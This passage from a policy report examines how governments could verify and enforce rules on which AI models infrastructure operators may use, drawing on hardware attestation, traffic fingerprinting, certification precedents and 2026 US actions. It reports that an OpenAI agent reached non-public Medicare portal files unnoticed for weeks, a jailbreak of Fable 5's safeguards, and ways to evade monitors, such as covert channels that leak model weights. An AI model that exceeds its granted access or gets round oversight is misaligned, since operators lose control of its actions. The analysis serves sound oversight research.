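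KNOX's rigidity might be a problem. A plan fixed in advance works for a routine email, but during a storm the adviser may need to consult a source that nobody expected, and KNOX would block that step even if it were harmless. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where the number of blocked actions is useful evidence for the regulator. In a live control room, the utility would need a quick way to approve a new plan.

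The prototype also relies on the processor's protections, and its security analysis leaves out attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have broken hardware protections of this type, and Duddu and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on manufacturers adding defences.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a design that would not rely on the AI chips' own reports. A device on every data link between a group of AI servers and the outside world would hash everything that passed through and send only the hashes to an inspector, while the operator kept the original data. The inspector could later pick some hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation and compare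 the results.

To check compliance with a certified-model rule, the facility could rerun selected requests on the certified model. If the answers matched, the operator had probably used that model. If they didn't, or if the operator could not produce the data, the inspector would have grounds to investigate.

The operator and the inspector might be rival governments, so the design does not require them to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a cable so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The device would also rewrite unused parts of each data packet and release packets on a fixed schedule to make it harder to hide messages in the traffic. This could delay traffic by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for written advice but could matter for automatic control of equipment.

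The inspector does not have to check everything. If a fraction $q$ of the operator's records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in $k$ random checks is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false reporting if 0.1% of records were false. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how rare false records are, but not on the size of the data centre. If one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. Random checks are therefore much better at catching an operator that routinely runs an uncertified model than one that uses it for a single dangerous task.

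Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other engineers have built similar equipment at full speed, so the gap may be due more to the simulation than to the design. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

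Rerunning a model exactly is a bigger problem. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's answers, so the inspector has to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would largely prevent such leaks, and some developers have already released such software. The design also fails if the site has a hidden connection that bypasses the device, so someone would still have to inspect the building.

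### Six layers of verification

Because each method has gaps like these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of verification. The proposal draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The layers are meant to check that a government describes its declared AI work accurately and has no undeclared AI work in known or hidden data centres. In principle, each complete layer could do this alone, so if one failed, the others would still provide evidence.

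| Layer | Evidence it provides | What it can add if another layer fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Detail that outside devices cannot capture | One side may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Signs of work that a compromised chip does not report | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
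| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | Signs of undeclared computing when digital records are unreliable | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Information about sites that have no monitoring devices | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Violations that nobody volunteers to report | Staff may lie without being caught |
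| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Evidence about a state that refuses to cooperate | Other countries may find it hard to verify |

The amount of protection depends on how independent the layers are. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, only one violation in 64 would get past all six. But some layers share weak points. Network taps and analog sensors may both need a trusted group of computers to analyse their data, and loyal accomplices can defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If each of those pairs always failed together, the six layers would work like four and miss one violation in 16.

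Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip-based and external-device layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner because they need little new technology. A country introducing a certified-model rule could therefore start with protected channels for whistleblowers while engineers work on the rest.

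The scheme covers very large-scale computing, in which thousands of AI chips run for months. It could support a rule about access to large data centres, but it would not detect a utility running an uncertified AI adviser on a few servers. To detect that, a regulator could use the scheme's simpler layers by interviewing control-room staff and encouraging them to report violations.

### Operators who want to cheat

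Most of the measurements were made with cooperative operators. The 95% classifier result came from customers who were not hiding their work. Duddu and colleagues did not assume that the machine's operating system could be trusted, but their experiments tested hidden instructions and unauthorised actions by the agent, not attempts by the owner to forge the record. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for an operator determined to cheat but have tested it only in simulation. None of these studies measured how often a motivated company could get an uncertified model past a gatekeeper, which a regulator would need to know to set a fine that deters.

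Readiness ratings cannot provide that number because they are expert judgements about published material. Ansari did not formally consult other experts for the April review and notes that secret or proprietary work may be more advanced. For the September review, Ansari searched the companies' documentation by keyword instead of reading it in full. The second rater did not review the ratings of how well defences work against different adversaries, and at least one of those ratings looks wrong. Ansari rates attested inference as adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not against a low-capability one, although a defence that stops the stronger attacker should also stop the weaker one.

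Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which specialists try to defeat a system before real attackers do. To test an infrastructure rule, a regulator could give a red team the same server, access and budget as a typical utility and count how often the team ran an uncertified model undetected.

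## Experience with certification gates in other fields

Until a regulator runs such a test, the best evidence of how a certification gate performs in daily use comes from fields that already have one. The third case below, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, involved no certificate, but it is a rare example of a chip maker restricting what owners could run on their own hardware.

| System | Gatekeeper | What it checks | Record |
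|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | The operating system | Microsoft's signature, or a place on a list of trusted older drivers | A log on each computer, with reports to Microsoft |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Proof that the server runs publicly logged software | A public log that nobody can secretly edit |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | The graphics card and its software | Whether the card is mining cryptocurrency | None, as there were no certificates |
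| Grid inverters | The electricity utility | A testing laboratory's certificate for that product | Public lists of certified products |
| FedRAMP | The US federal agency using a cloud service | The service's FedRAMP certification | A public website listing certified services |

### Signed drivers on Windows

A driver is a program that lets an operating system work with a piece of hardware, such as a printer. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one faulty or malicious program can crash the whole machine.

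From the early 2000s, outside companies issued signing certificates that Windows trusted, and driver makers used them to sign their own drivers. Waxman (2026) writes in Microsoft's *Advancing Windows driver security* that this programme gave "zero assurances" about the security and compatibility of the code. Driver makers also had to guard their own signing keys, and thieves stole some.

Microsoft took more than a decade to replace this system. In 2015 it announced that it would sign all new kernel drivers itself, but the industry was not ready. The rule remained "only a policy statement" (Microsoft, 2016) until 2016, when a new version of Windows enforced it on fresh installations. Even Microsoft's signature did not always involve testing. In 2015 OSR, a firm of Windows driver specialists, described a route that required a driver maker only to identify itself, accept some conditions and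 upload the driver, so the signature established who had submitted the driver but not whether it worked. Microsoft closed the older programme in 2021, but Windows continued to trust some drivers signed under it until an update in April 2026.

That update introduced the stricter rule in stages. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, each computer at first only logs the drivers it would have blocked. It starts blocking them after 100 hours of use and three restarts without such a driver, and the count restarts whenever one loads. This avoids breaking computers that work, but a computer that regularly uses an unapproved driver may never start to enforce the rule. A regulator could similarly have control systems log the models they would have refused before they start refusing them. But this trial period would need a fixed end date, or the rule would never take effect at utilities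 that keep using uncertified models.

The signature check would transfer easily to AI, because a model is also a set of files, but the testing would not. Driver makers now run Microsoft's standard test kit themselves and submit the results. This is reasonable for software with a narrow function, but an AI developer with the whole test kit could train its model to pass.

Owners can also turn off the Windows policy. That works for a rule meant to protect them from other people's software, but a certified-model rule would sometimes have to stop owners from running an uncertified model they prefer.

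### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone can send it to Apple's servers. Apple announced in June 2024 that devices would send these requests only to servers that could prove, by remote attestation, that they were running software listed in a tamper-proof public log. Willison (2024), a software developer, called this the most impressive part of the design.

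The device enforces the rule by encrypting each request so that only servers whose measured software matches a release in the log can decrypt it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access that would let company staff bypass the protections, even to repair a serious outage.

A utility could use the same method with a closed model on a supplier's servers. The utility's control system would encrypt grid data so that only a server running a certified model could read it. This would be stronger than checking a receipt afterwards, because an uncertified model would never have access to the data.

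However, a certified-model rule would lack much of what makes this practical for Apple. Apple designs the phone, the server and the software, so it does not need an attestation format that several manufacturers accept. It also has a commercial reason to prove that its servers are private, whereas some suppliers would gain by evading the rule. No one has to approve a release before Apple logs it. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can look for faults, but they may find them only after devices have started to trust it. A certified-model rule would have to add a certifier's approval to each log entry.

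### A limit that owners removed

In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming graphics card designed to mine cryptocurrency slowly, to leave more cards for gamers and steer large mining companies towards a separate product. It later extended the limit to other cards. ForkLog reported that Nvidia's finance chief said miners would not be able to unlock the cards fully. *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reported that people had partly or completely defeated all three versions of the limit by May 2022. That October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had apparently removed the limit. By then Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, could no longer be mined on graphics cards, so the limit had lost most of its purpose.

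Miners risked no fine or loss of access, so only the difficulty of defeating the limit deterred them. Once someone released a working method, everyone else could defeat the limit with almost no effort. A hardware limit with no penalty therefore has to withstand the most skilled attacker willing to share a method, not just the typical owner.

Nvidia's experience is a poor guide to chip licensing for data centres, which have fewer and more identifiable owners than gaming cards do, and a law could fine those owners. The limiter was also in effect a blocklist with one entry, and its protection was much weaker than the sealed enclosures that researchers now propose. Nvidia's experience still suggests that regulators should be cautious when a manufacturer assures them that nobody can unlock a chip.

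### Certified inverters on the power grid

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid uses. If thousands of inverters shut down during the same brief dip in voltage, a small fault can become a large one. Utilities therefore want to know in advance how each inverter will react. According to an explanation of California's connection rule on file with the state's utility regulator (CPUC, 2014), the main reason for requiring certified equipment is that it behaves predictably, so operators and emergency crews can plan around it.

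The American system has separate documents for performance, testing and connection. A performance standard, IEEE 1547-2018, sets out what equipment must do, such as staying connected through specified disturbances. A test standard, IEEE 1547.1-2020, specifies how to test whether it does. UL 1741, a certification standard for inverters, incorporates those tests in its Supplement SB. An accredited laboratory tests the product and lists it publicly if it passes. A connection rule, such as California's Rule 21, requires the certificate. The performance standard is voluntary until a state regulator or another responsible body adopts it, as EPRI's *Current Status of Equipment and Practices* explains.

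Each step toward certified inverters had to wait for the one before. Many states delayed adopting the 2018 performance standard because there were no certified products to buy, according to Energy-Storage.news' *The long-awaited IEEE standard that paves the way for more energy storage*. The test standard appeared in 2020, and the definitive edition of UL 1741 followed in September 2021. IEEE, the engineering association that writes the 1547 standards, warned that requiring compliant inverters before April 2023, about five years after the performance standard came out, could keep equipment off the grid only because nobody had certified it yet.

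QualityLogic's *1547.1 Update Webinar* (2021) cites a survey in which three leading laboratories estimated that testing each family of inverters would take 8 to 12 weeks, and that certifying about 80% of the families would take more than a year. If testing AI models took as long, a control-room adviser whose supplier retrains it every quarter could need its next test almost as soon as it had passed the last one.

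Inverters are much easier to certify than general-purpose models because they have few inputs and engineers can write down the correct response to each. A laboratory can vary the voltage and frequency across the whole permitted range and measure the response. Units of the same design should behave alike, so testing one gives good evidence about the rest. A language model accepts any text, and experts may disagree about the right answer. Even for inverters, the newer rules require some checks of the complete installation as well as the product certificate, according to EPRI.

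AI regulators could still follow the same order, agreeing first on required behaviour, then on tests, and making certificates compulsory only once enough certified products exist. There is no agreement yet on how a control-room adviser must behave, so it would be easier to start with the conventional safety function that limits its commands. The inverter standard is also a useful model for interoperability. It requires equipment to support at least one of three communication protocols, so manufacturers did not have to agree on a single one.

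### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has most of the institutions that a certified-model rule would need. The US government created it in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to review the same cloud service. For many services, the cloud company hired an approved assessor, an agency reviewed the results, and FedRAMP's staff made a final check. Other agencies could then rely on that work when deciding whether to use the service.

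For years the programme could not keep up with demand. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorisation had been taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and that just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. The cost is poorly documented. *FedRAMP History and the Road to 20x*, a vendor's page, puts a typical authorisation at $1 million to $3 million, which is only a rough guide. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed collecting data on assessment costs.

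By its own count, FedRAMP has since increased its authorisations from 49 services in the 2024 fiscal year to 144 in 2025, which cleared the backlog. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported a government estimate that authorisation now took about five weeks. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported that the total passed 500 in the spring of 2026, and FedRAMP's website later listed 557.

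The government credits much of this to FedRAMP 20x, a reform it announced in March 2025. But the first 20x pilot had produced only 12 authorisations by the end of September 2025, so most of that year's increase must have come from handling traditional applications faster. The new process relies on automation and measurable security indicators instead of long written descriptions. It has four levels, from Class A (entry-level) to Class D (the most sensitive uses), and companies no longer need an agency sponsor for Class A. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the old process ends on 11 June 2027.

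AI companies are among the early users of FedRAMP 20x. In the autumn of 2026, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, became the first company to earn a full Class C certification under 20x (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). ChatGPT and a government version of Google's Gemini hold pilot certifications, and Anthropic has applied. FedRAMP examines how a service protects government data but does not test whether its model gives sound advice. An AI certifier could reuse the security assessment but would have to test the model's behaviour separately.

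#### A product too widely used to refuse

Faster approval is valuable only if the certificate still shows that a product meets the standard. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The review started in 2020 and lasted almost five years. Reviewers repeatedly asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data, but never received the detail they wanted. By late 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. A new team later managed to examine only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

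FedRAMP authorised it anyway in December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use the product during the review, and by then so many relied on it that refusing authorisation would have disrupted their work. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, and the company's representative blamed the dispute over diagrams on the lack of a standard for drawing them.

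A certified-model rule could easily create the same problem. If utilities may run a model while its application is pending, a slow certifier will eventually have to either approve a doubtful model or disrupt the grid. If they must wait for approval, a backlog like FedRAMP's would keep good models out for years. A compromise would be to allow provisional use only for advice, at a limited number of sites and with a firm end date, so that the certifier can still refuse the model.

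FedRAMP also leaves the final judgement to its users. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff to make that decision, and a small water company would be even less able to make it. A certificate for infrastructure would need a clear pass mark so that the gatekeeper did not have to repeat the certifier's work. FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, and some former staff call it a rubber stamp. GSA replies that reforms have strengthened its oversight.

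#### Testing the emergency contact

FedRAMP's handling of urgent messages is more encouraging. In 2025 it found that badly maintained inboxes were keeping warnings about an emergency cybersecurity order from reaching cloud companies. It now sends every certified service a test message each quarter. In July 2026, 652 services responded and 10 did not, despite repeated emails and appeals through their government customers. FedRAMP (2026) named the 10 publicly and said it would revoke their certifications on 5 August unless they produced a plan to fix the problem.

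This would carry over to AI almost unchanged. A certifier could send practice revocation notices to utilities and model suppliers and measure how long each takes to respond. The test would cost little and would reveal communication failures before the certifier had to revoke a dangerous model's certification.

### Certifiers paid by the companies they examine

Microsoft had hired two firms, Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Both still recommended the product, according to a later ProPublica article on lessons for government AI. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA denies that the system creates an inherent conflict of interest. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence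 what they were unwilling to tell their clients, which suggests that it did not fully trust the official reports.

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much stronger evidence on how payment affects auditors. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

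Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly placed half in a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
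- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. The reform cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the reformed factories, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest people.

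Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues connect the larger cuts to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Accurate audits gave factories a reason to clean up because a bad report could lead to penalties. Similarly, an honest AI certifier would achieve little if gatekeepers kept admitting models that had failed certification.

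The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. It also covered only one Indian state and one kind of audit. Still, the same conflict of interest arises wherever a company picks and pays its auditor, as AI companies will under the White House accord.

Central payment would be simple to adopt for AI, since developers could pay a set fee into a common fund. Random assignment would be harder. If only two or three laboratories can test advanced models, a developer may be assigned one that also works for a competitor, and may reasonably object. Even so, a random draw between just two laboratories would stop the developer from choosing the more lenient one.

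Repeat tests might work better for AI than for factory emissions in one respect, because a second laboratory can load exactly the same model files and run the same tests, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But a regulator could not fairly punish a certifier when competent laboratories disagree about whether an AI adviser's answer was sound. Rechecks should therefore focus on questions with a clear right answer, such as whether the adviser recommended a switching sequence that would overload a line.

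If a regulator rechecks a random 20% of certificates and always recognises a false one, a certifier that has issued five false certificates has a 67% chance of being caught. Rechecks could also cover suppliers that certify themselves, as the EU AI Act allows for infrastructure. However, a supplier with one product would face only a 20% chance of detection. To deter it, the fine and the value of lost access would together have to exceed five times what it saved by cheating.

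## Case reports: governments restricting which AI models may be used

FedRAMP and the inverter rules developed over years, with published requirements and time for suppliers to prepare. In June 2026 the US government took two AI models offline in one evening with a private letter to their developer. That month the president also issued an order on testing new models, and a government request delayed another company's release. None of these three actions, or the others below, amounts to a certified-model rule, but each has a resource, a gatekeeper or a sanction that such a rule would need. Few involve a certificate, so the main comparison is between the criteria for deciding who or what gets access.

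### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models have reached that level. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

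A certified-model rule would decide which models a power utility may use, whereas the order helps decide who may use a powerful model early, and it favours infrastructure operators. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, presumably so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similarly powerful tools. Designation as a covered model therefore indicates that a model could be dangerous, and a utility could not treat it as evidence that the model gives sound advice.

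The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers refuse or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

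The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had still not published it in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

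Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. But a certifier can keep its questions secret and still publish what the test measures and what score a model needs. A utility would need at least that information to decide whether to rely on a certificate.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both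 models for everyone.

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had bypassed its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

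Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the most worrying result, code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could do so, including several weaker ones. These are Anthropic's own tests, but they bear directly on whether removing Fable 5 made attacks any harder.

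On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic said some of the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

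By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the government kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the controls.

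The resource here was access to the two models, Anthropic was the gatekeeper, and the sanction came from export law. The criterion was the user's nationality, although the government's complaint was about the model's safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, all users lost access. A cloud company could face the same problem if a government suddenly told it to exclude uncertified models it could not identify. It would have to stop a great deal of legitimate work or break the rule. Legislators would need to make sure gatekeepers can perform a check before requiring it.

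The controls also show what revocation without a grace period looks like. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and its customers had no notice at all. Whether such a sudden stop was justified depended on how dangerous the model was, and the two sides had no common measure of that. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft considers four things:

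- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

A certifier could use such a score to decide whether to revoke a certificate immediately or give a few days' notice. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first point, because users could already get the same help from existing models. The weakness is that developers are drafting the scale a regulator might use to judge their products, so a public body should at least review it.

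### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. It said it sent the government customers' names and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

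OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this sort of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the process as the best route to a wider release within weeks. It also said that Sol, the most capable version, had not crossed the company's own threshold for critical cyber risk. The government may have used a stricter threshold, but it published no criterion that anyone could use to check its decision.

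As with the Anthropic list, the government was approving customers one by one. That can work for a few dozen large organisations during a short preview, but it would be much harder under a permanent rule covering thousands of water companies, hospitals and banks. Most of them would need a standard they could meet without negotiating individually.

### Voluntary testing or licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events created a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The Commerce Department had shown that it could remove a leading model from the market. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its release, and in July it waited for the government's approval before launching widely. The article says that a developer that had watched all these steps would expect to need permission, even though no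 single step created a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, another critic of the order, likewise describes the result as an involuntary preapproval system.

The administration gives a different account. The order states that it does not create a licence, and officials describe the testing framework as voluntary. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against one company with a serious unrepaired flaw. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. In this account, the controls were an emergency measure, unrelated to whether developers had to submit models for testing.

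The administration is right about the text of the order, since a developer can decline a request without breaking it, but the critics explain the incentives better. After 12 June, a developer thinking of refusing a White House request had to consider that it might lose its best product, whatever the order said about licensing. But the claim that OpenAI agreed for this reason is an inference. It might have agreed anyway to help shape the testing process it expected to use for later models. If a developer refused such a request and released its model without consequences, that would be strong evidence for the administration's account.

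The two sides are closer on whether government should ever block a model. The Center for American Progress objected to the absence of rules, and wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to block models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also objected to the absence of rules, and said in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

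### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a problem that would remain even if the scheme were truly voluntary. The NSA helps set the standard for a covered model, and its director decides which models meet it. If the agency chose a poor test, no qualified person outside it could notice. Under the order, other agencies help develop the test and advise the director on each decision, but they are all part of the same government, and the test is classified.

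The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess developers. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

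This would remove the conflict of interest found among auditors in Gujarat. It would do less to protect a developer from an unfair government, because the centres depend on federal funding. A company in a dispute with the Defense Department might reasonably want an assessor that the department did not sponsor. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small water company could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it believed it had met.

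### Restricting Chinese models

Another approach is to restrict models by country of origin. In November 2026 the chairs of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models. It found that American companies already use these models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best American ones. The investigation obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

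Under that proposal, federal agencies, their contractors and infrastructure operators would screen AI models by the developer's nationality, and the natural sanction would be loss of the contract. The report is not binding, and its recommendations would become procurement rules only if Congress enacted them or an agency wrote them into its purchasing terms. The ban on DeepSeek's products in civilian federal agencies is already binding, but it covers only one company.

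The committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. FedRAMP had the same difficulty with Microsoft's GCC High. Both cases are reasons to decide what infrastructure may use before operators depend on it.

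The House report acknowledges that tracing derivatives of Chinese models is far harder than locating equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mobile phone mast, but a company can download a Chinese model once, fine-tune it, rename it and build it into a product that another company sells to a utility. Each step changes the files or hides them from the next buyer, so a blocklist of file hashes would miss the result. A more practical rule would require each supplier to sign a declaration of which model it started from. A supplier could still lie, but if an investigator proved it, there would be a clear offence to prosecute.

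If an American firm retrains a Chinese model until it behaves very differently, the model's origin may no longer be a good guide to its risks. One reason to consider origin anyway is that tests can miss hidden faults. According to the report, Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A government that suspects deliberate sabotage therefore has reason not to rely on tests alone. But a ban based on origin does not keep out unsafe models from approved countries, so it could supplement a certificate for control-room use but not replace it.

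The report also shows a gap in the scheme for closed models. In September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The August framework excludes open models, so an attacker denied access to an American model may soon be able to download a similar open one. Restricting access to the closed model would still give defenders those five months to repair their systems.

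### New York's inventory order

Utilities and regulators must know which models a utility uses before they can comply with or enforce any of these rules. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber that quotes the order, says the reports were due by 16 November unless the commission granted an extension. For each use, the utility had to describe the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. A second filing had to explain how the utility tests its AI systems and how staff can override them.

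The order does not restrict any model, so it has no access criterion or gatekeeper. A commission staff member called it "step zero". It is still closer to a certified-model rule for infrastructure than most of the federal actions, because it deals with the operator and with what the AI is for. The Arizona utility regulator opened a similar inquiry in March but began by gathering evidence from utilities and holding a workshop.

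An inventory goes out of date quickly. A supplier may replace the model behind a scheduling tool without telling the utility, or staff may give an AI adviser access to new data. New York's order requires only the two initial filings, though the commission's chair said that utilities will report twice a year. If those reports are six months apart, a change made just after one could stay off the regulator's list for nearly six months. To enforce a certified-model rule, the regulator would need to add each model's version and hash to the inventory and require utilities to report important changes as they happen.

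Ampyx Cyber illustrates the visibility problem with an incident in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government Medicare portal, and OpenAI did not notice for about eight weeks. A utility whose supplier controls the agent will usually know less about the agent's actions than the developer does. A regulator can use an accurate inventory to check what a system is supposed to do, but would need logs to find out what it has done.

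### Remote access to advanced chips

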